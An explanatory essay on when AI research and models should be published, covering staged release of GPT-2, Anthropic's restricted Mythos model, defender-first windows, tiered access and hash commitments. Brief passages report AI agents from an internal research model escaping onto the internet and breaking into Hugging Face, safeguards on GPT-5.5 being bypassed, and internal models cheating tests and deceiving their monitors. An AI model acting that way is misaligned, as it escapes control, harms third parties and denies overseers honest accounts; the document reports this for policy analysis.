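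Shevlane and Dafoe take into account what attackers could discover without any publication. Gokaslan and Cohen relied partly on this consideration when they claimed that malicious groups could build the model themselves. A publisher can test that claim by asking who the attackers are and what they can do. Pointing to the most capable attackers, such as a state with its own AI researchers, is not enough, since publication may still help many weaker groups.

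### A voice-cloning method

Suppose a laboratory has a method for copying someone's voice from a short recording. Telephone fraudsters probably could not have invented it, and most could not build a working system from a paper, but many could run a finished program. The laboratory would therefore help them much more by releasing the code and weights than by describing the idea.

Defenders would gain less. Banks already know about voice fraud, so the publication would not alert them to anything. It might help them build a detector, but the detector would be hard to use. Suppose ten in every million calls are fake and a detector judges 95% of calls correctly, whether fake or genuine. For every million calls, it would catch nine or ten fakes and also flag about 50,000 genuine calls. Using it would also mean paying for the computing and letting software monitor private conversations.

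A simpler defence is to ring back on a known number before sending money. A company can require its accounts department to do this, but nobody can require it of every family that might get a call from a supposed grandchild in trouble. On these factors, releasing the code or weights helps attackers more than defenders.

The laboratory might reply that fraudsters can already download something just as good. Shevlane and Dafoe reject both this argument and the one about future publication, since every group can call its own contribution incremental. Their objection is reasonable when each release makes fakes cheaper or more convincing. But if the new method offers fraudsters no improvement, withholding it protects nobody, because a new rule for researchers cannot withdraw what is already public.

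### A method for finding software flaws

A method for finding software flaws with AI seems a better candidate for publication, because defenders can patch what it finds. But publishing a method creates more patching work than reporting a single flaw, because everyone who can run the method can find many flaws in other people's software, and each needs its own patch. The argument for disclosure therefore depends on whether defenders can patch flaws as fast as people find them.

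Withholding a publication would probably not delay attackers for long. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that reviews AI's effect on this kind of research, compares Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos Preview with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model released four months after selected partners got access to Mythos. In Anthropic's test, GLM 5.3 produced a complete working attack in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos.

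CVE, the public register of software flaws, gained 89,749 records between January and October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. People and teams with no previous credit received 70% of the credits for finding these flaws, up from 51% in 2025. Both increases are what one would expect if AI were helping less experienced people find flaws, but few records name the tool used.

Software makers have so far kept up with the reports they handle. Lbath and colleagues examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that reports flaws to makers and gives them 120 days to respond. In every year from 2016 to 2026, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days. It rose to 148 days in the most recent quarter, but that figure covers only 28 fixes.

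Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied 13 large US organisations with early access to Mythos. Their disclosures of flaws more than doubled relative to those of Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from its models, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, but the number exploited did not change, so much of the fall may reflect the larger number of disclosures. There is no sign that attackers exploited the additional flaws.

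These results are encouraging, but they come from well-staffed companies using a model that was unavailable to attackers. They also leave out flaws that the companies have found but not yet disclosed. Anthropic said its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, whereas Mosk's estimates imply only about 470 additional disclosures a month.

Smaller software projects seem to have much more trouble keeping up. Many rely on a few people to maintain the code, and outsiders can now send them far more reports than they can handle. Lbath and colleagues compared how many reports led to fixes under different programmes.

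| Programme | How it reports flaws | Reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep (Google) | Selected reports | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain | Selected reports | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| Anthropic, with review by a firm | In bulk | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet | In bulk | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

The programmes differ in the software they examine and the seriousness of what they find, and maintainers have had less time to deal with recent reports. Slow fixing is also older than language models. Between 2019 and 2023, only 26% of reports from an automated tool called syzbot were fixed within 90 days. But an unfixed report doesn't protect users, and a leaked list of such reports would be very useful to an attacker.

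*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models the problem as a queue. If AI multiplies discoveries, either the capacity to fix them has to grow in proportion or people have to cut the number of reports that need action. A team that receives 100 valid reports a month and can fix 120 has no lasting backlog. If reports double and its capacity stays the same, the backlog grows by 80 a month.

A patch protects people only once they install it. Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*, cites Verizon figures on flaws that attackers were already known to be using. Organisations fully fixed 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43. Qualys, a security company that contributed to Verizon's report, counted 78% more instances, while the median time it measured from detection to closure stayed at nine days. Teams apparently worked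 as fast as before but got to a smaller share of the problems, even before the surge of 2026.

Installing patches slowly is more dangerous now because attackers can use AI to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it repairs. Lbath and colleagues report that Mythos turned public fixes into working browser attacks within hours, and that GLM 5.3 developed attacks on six releases of Firefox using only public information. In both cases, a patch meant to give defenders the advantage showed the attacker where the flaw was.

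Real attacks have not yet sped up noticeably. Among flaws that the US government listed as exploited within 90 days of their CVE record, the median delay before listing has been two to five days every year since 2022. Lbath and colleagues can't tell whether defenders have absorbed the extra flaws or whether attackers haven't yet used these systems at scale. Attackers may also have little need for new flaws. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that known flaws, slow patching and stolen credentials remain central to break-ins at companies.

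Reporting a flaw privately to a maker who can fix it still helps defenders more than attackers. But the usual period of secrecy is becoming less safe, because several people may find the same flaw. In October 2026, three parties reported within six weeks the same flaw in PHP, a programming language used on many websites. Attempts to exploit it began before the agreed period of secrecy ended.

Publishing the method is harder to justify on security grounds. It helps companies that can scan and repair their own code, but exposes those that rely on overworked maintainers or install updates late. A publisher could improve the balance by also releasing tools that test and repair flaws. Over time, defenders can prevent whole classes of flaw. Google's move to programming languages that rule out common memory errors helped cut those errors from 76% of Android's flaws in 2019 to below 20% in 2025.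 But such changes take years, and open-weight models have been following restricted ones within months.

### What the framework leaves out

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework deals with people who intend to cause harm, so it does not directly cover accidents. They suggest extending it by replacing attackers with careless users. The remedy may then be to fix the technology itself. For example, the developer of a text generator that produces racist abuse could delay publication until that is fixed.

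They also set aside structural effects, such as unemployment or military instability, which a technology can cause as it spreads even if nobody misuses it. A better submarine detector might pass every test in the framework and still make two nuclear powers more nervous of each other.

The framework's largest omission is probably the ordinary value of open research, including scientific progress, economic growth and public scrutiny of laboratories. For example, to replicate GPT-2, Gokaslan and Cohen had to build a substitute for the training data that OpenAI had kept private. By April 2023, people were downloading their dataset almost 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023). Shevlane and Dafoe accept that such benefits can outweigh a loss of security, so a finding that helps attackers more than defenders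 may still be worth publishing.

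## Staged release and head starts for defenders

A publisher who expects a finding to help attackers can delay its release until defenders have had time to prepare. In a staged release, the publisher puts out a finding or model in steps and watches for harm between them. In a defender-first window, selected defenders get the capability before the public does. Both approaches help only if the publisher controls the timing of release and defenders gain more from the delay than attackers do.

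### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that continued a text from its headline or opening line. Its fake news stories included invented statistics and quotations. OpenAI had trained it in four sizes, and the larger ones generally wrote more coherently. According to The Verge, OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version but withheld the full model and the training data because it feared people would use them for misleading articles, spam and abuse.

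OpenAI released the rest over nine months.

| 2019 | What OpenAI released |
|---|---|
| February | The paper and the smallest model, with 124 million weights |
| May | A model with 355 million weights, and sample text from all four sizes |
| August | A model with 774 million weights, and a first report on the release |
| November | The full model, with about 1.5 billion weights, and an updated report |

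*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI wanted to use what it learned from each model size when deciding about the next. It also wanted to give researchers time to work on protections and the public time to become more suspicious of what it read. The sample text released in May was probably the most useful part for defenders, who could train detectors on the full model's writing six months before the public could run it.

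Four research groups got earlier access, either by signing a non-commercial agreement or through a secure interface. They studied how easily people fall for generated disinformation, how extremists might use the model, how biased it was, and whether software could detect its output. The Cornell University group found that as models got larger, further increases in size did less to make their text harder for people to distinguish from human text. The last releases may therefore have added less danger than one would expect from their size.

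Others copied the model before the nine months were over. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, replicated GPT-2 and planned to publish his version, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. The two Brown University students published theirs, which left OpenAI in control only of when it released its own model. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that withholding the model could no longer keep the capability secret, because OpenAI had already described the model and released a smaller one, and motivated groups could replicate the results.

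### What the nine months showed

OpenAI watched websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It found people discussing misuse of GPT-2 but no direct misuse. The discussions had declined by mid-May, and the people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. OpenAI thought press coverage of its announcement had prompted the discussions, which would make this an example of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. People later discussed using the model for spam and phishing, but OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had started writing the code.

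This is weak evidence that staging worked. Misuse may have been low because defenders had time to prepare, or because GPT-2 was not much use to criminals. The full model also became public only at the end of the period, so the monitoring mostly covered smaller versions. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that they could not easily observe states or sophisticated criminal groups, and that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

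From the start, critics thought the danger was exaggerated. Delip Rao, who had worked on detecting fake news, told The Verge that writing quality rarely limits people who spread misinformation, since they can copy and paste from other stories. Spam filters also use signals such as the sender's address and recent activity, so better prose alone would not get past them. Rao said OpenAI had not spent enough time proving that the model was dangerous.

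Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed research at the chipmaker Nvidia, objected to withholding GPT-2. She argued that most academics could not afford to recreate the model, but a state that wanted to automate propaganda easily could. Withholding it would therefore keep it from researchers looking for countermeasures and do little to stop the most capable attackers.

Miles Brundage of OpenAI replied that the company had been warning about increasingly capable text generators in general, as well as GPT-2, and should have distinguished the two more clearly. He pointed out that releasing the full model would be irreversible. OpenAI had told journalists that the model sometimes failed, but many headlines presented it as too dangerous to release.

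A developer that runs a staged release decides who gets early access, which can discourage criticism. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that outside auditors may fear losing their access if they publish unflattering results. It proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose the early recipients. There is also no standard for how long the stages should last. Solaiman notes that substantial research into a model's social effects takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

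### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's research director when it held back GPT-2. Seven years later, as head of Anthropic, he held back Claude Mythos Preview, with much stronger evidence of danger. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

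Anthropic made the model available to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It kept the weights and offered only hosted access.

Unlike OpenAI with GPT-2, Anthropic never formally planned to make this version of Mythos generally available, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). The company hoped to release other models of similar ability once it had developed safeguards against misuse.

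Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the arrangement. Mint points out that after the free credits ran out, partners would pay five times the price of Anthropic's previous best model. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, comparing the approach to announcing a bomb and selling bomb shelters. But Google, a direct competitor, joined the project, which Mint takes as a sign that the threat was credible. Mint also considers the head start sensible, because companies could scan and repair their code before shipping it.

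Partners with their own security teams used their early access to find many bugs. Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), from 22 May, reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. These are Anthropic's and its partners' own accounts, but they fit Mosk's findings on large companies with early access.

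Open-source projects had much more difficulty, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that by 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of fixes for 97. The dashboard's 2 November update (Anthropic, 2026) lists 5,087 reported flaws and 629 fixes. The share with a known fix doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one grew from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three fixes a day.

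Anthropic may miss some fixes because maintainers do not always announce them, and the figures include flaws that its other models found. Outsiders also had trouble checking the early claims. The security company VulnCheck found that the dashboard listed only 27 fixed flaws nearly three weeks after its launch, although Anthropic had claimed 88 published advisories. Even a FreeBSD flaw from the April announcement was missing. The November version lists that flaw and many others, so delay seems to explain at least part of the discrepancy.

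The dashboard also partly addresses the problem of proving a claim without helping attackers. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from the details but does not reveal them. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recompute the code to check that it has not changed them.

### How long the head start lasted

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later in April. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found it about as capable as Mythos. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports average success rates on expert-level security tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos.

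AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network. They started without any passwords and had to complete 32 steps to reach a protected database. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to The Decoder. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos in three, a difference too small to show which was better. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the promised head start was disappearing faster than expected.

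But OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to refuse dangerous security requests from everyone except people it had vetted. AISI found a way around these safeguards with six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer reports that AISI could not verify the final version. If the fix worked, most attackers still lacked a substitute for Mythos; otherwise, the public head start had lasted less than a month.

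Attackers may not have needed a model as strong as GPT-5.5. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, cites an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with more guidance from its user. This suggests a skilled attacker could have had much of the capability before Anthropic announced anything.

The head start was clearly over about four months after the launch, when GLM 5.3, the open-weight model that nearly matched Mythos, came out. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) had predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to 12 months. GLM 5.3 came out about two months after that prediction, and anyone could download its weights.

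Four months is short compared with the time it usually takes to repair software. By convention, a researcher who finds a flaw gives the maker 90 days to fix it before publishing the details. For a flaw reported on the day Glasswing launched, this period ended in early July, about a month before GLM 5.3 became available, but for one reported in late May, it ended afterward. Users then had to install the fix, which could take weeks more.

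On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, including power, water and healthcare providers, which had been poorly represented in the first group. These organisations had about two months before the release of GLM 5.3, less time than the first group had. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, so even the enlarged project reached well under 1% of them.

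Access was also uneven within the US government. In April, Transformer reported that the National Security Agency was using Mythos while CISA, the agency that helps protect civilian infrastructure, apparently had no access. In October, Anthropic opened a broader programme that security professionals can apply to, with three levels of access.

### Astra and Argon

In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level in the company's own safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the company planned to release the model broadly but initially limit its strongest security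 capabilities to trusted testers. The public can then use the model for other work, but the restriction depends on safeguards that have to withstand millions of users.

On 30 September, Google said it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the general public for now, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

### Whom withholding delays

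Anandkumar complained that withholding GPT-2 would delay academics but not states. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this idea mathematically. Withholding delays only people who can't get the same capability another way, such as by stealing the weights, distilling the model, buying access through an intermediary or using a foreign rival's model.

Commey distinguishes three groups: sophisticated adversaries, who actively look for substitutes for a withheld capability; opportunistic adversaries, who use whatever is easy to get; and a large, scattered population of defenders. Sophisticated adversaries and defenders each obtain a substitute at a constant average rate per year. If the adversaries' rate is higher, withholding gives them an advantage, because they spend more time with the capability while defenders are still waiting for it.

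In Commey's baseline, adversaries obtain substitutes for a withheld model at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70. After a year, 61% of adversaries and 50% of defenders would have a substitute. Releasing the model at the start would have given it to the other 39% of adversaries and 50% of defenders, so defenders would have gained more. Opportunistic adversaries would have gained the most, however, because nearly all of them would otherwise have had no substitute.

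The result reverses if adversaries find substitutes at only 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5. Release would then add 3.7 times as much capability to the adversaries as to the defenders. Even when defenders gain more access, release can still be harmful if each attacker does more damage than a defender can prevent. Comparing the rates shows which side withholding delays more, but people still have to judge how much each delay matters.

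### The chance that defenders finish first

In Commey's model, a defender-first window succeeds only if a defender has protection in place before the adversary finds a substitute and before the public release. Commey gives the probability as

[μ/(μ+λ)](1−e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders finish deploying protection, λ is the rate at which the adversary obtains a substitute, and τ is the length of the window in years. The first part, μ/(μ+λ), is the chance that defenders would beat the adversary if the window never closed. The second is the chance that at least one of them finishes before the window closes.

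If the window is one year, and the defender needs two years on average (μ = 0.5) and the adversary three months (λ = 4), the first part is 0.5 ÷ 4.5, or 0.111, and the second is 1 − e^(−4.5), or 0.989. The probability is their product, 0.11.

With μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95, the defender needs about five months on average and the adversary about 13. The first part is then 0.725 and the second 0.968, so their product is 0.70. The table shows how the result changes with the length of the window.

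| Length of the window | Slow defender, fast adversary (μ = 0.5, λ = 4) | Fast defender, slow adversary (μ = 2.5, λ = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| 6 months | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 1 year | 0.11 | 0.70 |
| No limit | 0.11 | 0.72 |

Extending the delay before release helps defenders who can make repairs quickly for the first several months, but it does almost nothing for slow defenders, because adversaries will usually have a substitute for whatever is being withheld long before the repairs are finished. When defenders are slow, a publisher would do more good by paying for repairs than by delaying the release further.

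The formula also shows that a four-month head start requires defenders to work fast. If adversaries take four months on average to find a substitute, λ is 3 per year. For even a 75% chance of finishing first, with no limit on the window, defenders need a μ of 9 per year, which means finishing in about 40 days on average. Software makers in the Zero Day Initiative typically took more than three months just to produce a fix.

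These calculations assume that the adversary's chance of finding a substitute stays constant and that no single event affects everyone at once. The release of an open-weight model breaks the second assumption because it gives every adversary and every excluded defender a substitute on the same day. The formula also leaves out failed repairs and leaks from the selected defenders. Leaks would make the window less useful, and they probably become more likely as a publisher adds defenders to improve coverage.

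### Comparing four policies

Commey also compares the overall effects of four release policies, counting the benefits of access, the harm from misuse and the fact that nobody can recall released weights. The model has 13 main inputs, including how fast each side acquires substitutes, how common opportunistic misuse is, and how many casual attackers built-in safeguards deter. Commey tested 2,048 combinations of input values spread across set ranges and recorded which policy did best in each.

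| Policy | Share of combinations in which it did best |
|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards, released immediately | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window, then open weights with safeguards | 31.3% |
| Controlled access only | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions, released immediately | 6.8% |

These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, and none of the inputs comes from measurement, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. When Commey narrowed the ranges, controlled access did best in 7.7% of combinations. With wider ranges, it did best in 32.3%, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. The 43.6% figure therefore mostly reflects Commey's assumptions and is weak evidence for open release.

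The comparison is more useful for showing which facts would change the answer. Controlled access did best in 2.5% of combinations in the quarter of the range with the least opportunistic misuse, but in 38.2% in the quarter with the most. Safeguarded open weights did better when a broad community of defenders produced more protection. They outperformed minimally restricted weights in most cases because safeguards that an expert can remove still stop some casual attackers.

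At Commey's baseline values, a defender-first window of 1.72 years did slightly better than immediate release with safeguards. Commey warns against reading this as a recommendation, partly because the calculation limited the window to two years. The result also seems hard to apply to a field in which an open-weight model came close to Mythos after four months.

A July 2026 incident shows why the model gives defenders their own substitution rate. AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and its staff tried to use leading hosted models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The hosted models refused because the material contained real attack commands, so the staff finished the work on their own machines with GLM 5.2, an earlier open-weight model. Commey cautions that one case can't show how often safeguards block defenders, but the restrictions on hosted models did slow down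 a legitimate defender here.

### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can also withhold a model indefinitely and use it only internally. Some researchers had adopted a similar policy for their findings before GPT-2. The Verge reports that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, decided in November 2018 to keep its research private unless it explicitly chose to publish it.

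When Mythos appeared, Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* suggested that companies might begin to routinely keep their best models for themselves. By August, Anthropic had described an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had no plans to release the model but called such exploratory versions a normal part of research. In September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had used an unreleased model stronger than Astra to write a proof for one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics.

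Keeping a model internal stops the public from misusing it directly, but it gives outside defenders no head start. If no defender has access, μ in Commey's formula is zero, and so is the chance that early access protects anyone. Meanwhile, rivals can develop their own version, and a company may speed them up by announcing what its internal model has achieved, as OpenAI perhaps did with o1.

An internal model can also cause harm outside the company without anyone publishing or stealing it. Commey notes that OpenAI's investigation traced the Hugging Face break-in mainly to an internal research model. OpenAI was testing the model's hacking ability with reduced safeguards when the agents got onto the internet.

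In November 2026, Axios reported on growing alarm among staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises their concerns. Training that rewards models for passing tests can teach them to cheat, and the most advanced internal models reportedly gave deceptive explanations of their reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether future models should stay internal. Some wanted to stop training new ones, while others thought the companies could fix the problems.

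The sources are anonymous and outsiders can't test the models, so it is hard to judge how widespread or serious the behaviour is. Neither company dismissed the concerns in its published reply. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

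One compromise under consideration, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, is to give businesses and scientists limited access to the models. This would spread some of the benefits and let more outsiders examine them, but the company would still have to control the models during its own tests. Anthropic has also delayed the start of training for one recent model to strengthen its security first.

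## Publishing a result while holding back the method

A developer that keeps a model to itself may still want other people to know what the model can do, whether to warn them, get credit for a discovery, or give governments evidence for policy. Several techniques let a publisher announce a result without handing over the means of producing it. Readers then have to take part of the result on trust, and people who would misuse it usually still learn something.

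### Redaction

The simplest technique is to publish a paper and leave out the dangerous parts. In 2022, Urbina and colleagues warned that someone could use a model for designing medicines to design toxic molecules instead. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design for cancer, they published their result but withheld operational detail. The demonstration showed how easily someone could redirect such a model, but nobody synthesised the molecules, so it did not establish whether they would be as toxic as the model predicted.

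The redacted paper was probably enough to serve as a warning. Regulators and companies that sell drug-design software need to know that the misuse is easy, but they don't need a list of molecules. However, the redactions that stop people from copying the work also stop sceptics from checking it.

The paper still revealed its central idea, which is simple enough for later reviews to summarise in a sentence. In Bostrom's terms, redaction can remove a data hazard but leave an idea hazard. Someone with suitable software and training might well fill in the rest, much as users of DialoGPT found substitute code for the piece Microsoft had left out. Redaction protects more when the missing part took a lot of money or rare skill to produce.

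### Tiered access

Redacting a paper withholds the same details from a biosecurity researcher as from someone planning an attack. Tiered access is meant to distinguish between these readers by publishing the paper openly but giving its sensitive data or code only to vetted applicants.

Microsoft researchers used this approach for a 2025 paper in *Science* on AI-designed proteins and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. They developed the access system while preparing the manuscript, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. They run it with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. Researchers who want the restricted data or methods apply to IBBIS with their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request.

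An outside committee has an advantage over the authors in deciding who gets access, because authors might be tempted to turn away a critic, while IBBIS has no result of its own to defend. The public still can't check the restricted part, but it can see whether qualified people with access confirm or dispute the findings.

Once the committee approves an applicant, however, control is much weaker than with hosted access. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the material, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten recipients and 63% with 100. Admitting more people therefore increases the risk of a leak, although it also makes the checking more thorough. Somebody also has to keep reviewing applications for as long as the material stays dangerous, which may be long after its authors have moved on to other work.

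The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes a similar system for the AI tools that biologists use. Providers would match access controls to the tool's risk level, and the framework covers who counts as a legitimate user and how to verify them. It also presents managed access as a basis for overseeing what people do with a tool, which seems realistic for a tool that stays on its provider's servers but much less so for one that users download. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) discusses the framework alongside a proposal in *Science* for governing biological data, since restricting a tool may achieve little if anyone can get the data needed to build another.

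### Committing to a hidden document

A publisher can also prove that it has a document without showing it to anyone, by posting a cryptographic hash like those Anthropic publishes for software flaws. The standard function SHA-256, for example, turns "hello" into a 64-character hash that begins 2cf24dba5fb0, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db32271. No one knows a practical way to recover an arbitrary text from its hash, or to find two texts with the same hash.

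Suppose a researcher finds a software flaw and writes a report on 1 March. She adds a long random string to the report, calculates the hash of the whole text, and posts the hash on a public site that records the date. After the software's maker releases a fix in June, she publishes the report with its random string. Anyone can then hash that text and compare the result with the hash from March. If they match, she had that exact text by 1 March and can claim priority over somebody who reported the flaw in April.

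The match is no evidence that the report is true, because the code would have matched even if she had described a flaw that doesn't exist.

The random string stops people from guessing the text. If a report contained only the name of one of 680 programs, one of 50 types of flaw and a line number up to 10,000, there would be 340 million possible reports, and a computer testing a million a second would get through them in under six minutes. Real reports are longer and harder to guess, but adding a random string as a precaution takes little effort.

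A dishonest publisher could also post hashes of 100 guesses and later reveal only the one that came true. Readers therefore need to see the full list of hashes, including those whose contents the publisher never reveals.

Anthropic published hashes for many of the flaws that were still unpatched when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. By 2 November, the public ledger on its disclosure dashboard had 7,349 entries. One from 1 November, beginning 7a7d464d009b, shows only the hash and a date because Anthropic had not yet told the software's maintainers about the flaw. One from the day before, beginning 0148f65dd05a, also shows that Anthropic had reported the flaw and that both Claude and an outside security firm considered it highly severe. Anthropic adds the project's name and the type of flaw only when the disclosure period ends.

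The ledger deals fairly well with selective disclosure, since an entry that Anthropic withdraws keeps its hash and date. The dates are less reliable because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated or listed the hash. For independent proof of timing, outsiders have to rely on when the hash first appeared in a copy that someone else kept. Each version of the dashboard also has its own hash, so people can check its figures against the underlying record.

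Anthropic relies on people who see the details to show that the flaws are real. Six outside security firms try to reproduce findings before Anthropic reports them. By November they had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94% as valid, although that figure includes flaws that others had already reported and some that maintainers are unlikely to fix. But Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without this check, and warns that these may include false alarms.

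The firms also compared Claude's severity ratings with their own and agreed in 88% of cases overall, but less often on the flaws Claude rated critical. Of those 302 flaws, the firms rated 170 (56%) critical and the rest lower. Anthropic attributes the lower ratings to the firms' knowledge of how each project judges severity. Hashes could not have revealed this disagreement, because a hash matches its report whether or not the report exaggerates.

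### Proxy tasks

To test whether an AI model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, researchers use proxy tasks, which are safer but need some of the same knowledge or skill. They might ask volunteers to plan work with a harmless microbe, or to answer questions about why an experiment failed. The researchers can then publish the scores while keeping the questions and answers private.

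A result on a proxy task proves that a model helps with that task, but how much it would help with the real one is a matter of judgement. A written test may exaggerate the danger because it leaves out the manual skill, materials and patience that laboratory work takes. A test of isolated questions could also understate the danger, because it could miss the help a model gives by correcting someone's mistakes over months.

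In Zhang and colleagues' study of biology novices, language models more than tripled the novices' accuracy, but most of their answers were still wrong. Whether that matters depends on which answers they got right. Someone who gets the hardest step right may be able to look up the others, while someone who gets only the easier steps right may still fail. Readers can't tell from aggregate scores which case is closer to the truth, and giving them enough detail to tell would reveal where the models help most.

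Besides helping security, keeping the questions private prevents a developer from training its next model on the answers. But readers must then trust that the evaluators chose good questions. Publishing the scores also carries the attention hazard that Zhang and colleagues acknowledged in their paper.

### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

A developer can keep a whole system secret and still publish what it produces. Mathematics is well suited to this because a reader can check a proof without knowing who or what wrote it. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a long-standing conjecture in geometry. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* later presented ten more results.

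OpenAI then made a much larger claim on 21 September, with much less evidence. Its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* stated that a model whose training began on 28 August had solved more than 100 open problems, but did not say which ones. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (2026) reports that mathematicians complained they couldn't verify claims without proofs.

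The company asked nine mathematicians, who call themselves the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), for advice. According to AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the members are unpaid, work independently of any AI company and cannot decide what a company does.

AGMAI surveyed mathematicians and received more than 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asks laboratories to publish, for each result, the name of the model, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. It also asks them to explain how they chose the problems and how many of similar difficulty their models failed to solve. AGMAI makes these requests reluctantly, because it would prefer laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use.

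OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 6 October, in 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems. OpenAI included summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the groups and supplied many proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

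Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* points out that OpenAI did not follow all the advice. It withheld the prompts and the computing time for individual problems, and had not named the model. The table shows how this limited what outsiders could check.

| Claim | What OpenAI published | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The proofs are correct | The proofs, with Lean code for about 42% of the main results | Yes, but slowly where there is no Lean code |
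| The results are new | The proofs and their citations | Yes, by searching earlier work |
| An average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing | The average | No |
| Nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent | A statement to *Scientific American* | No |
| The model succeeds at a certain rate | The approximate number of problems it tried | Not without the failures |

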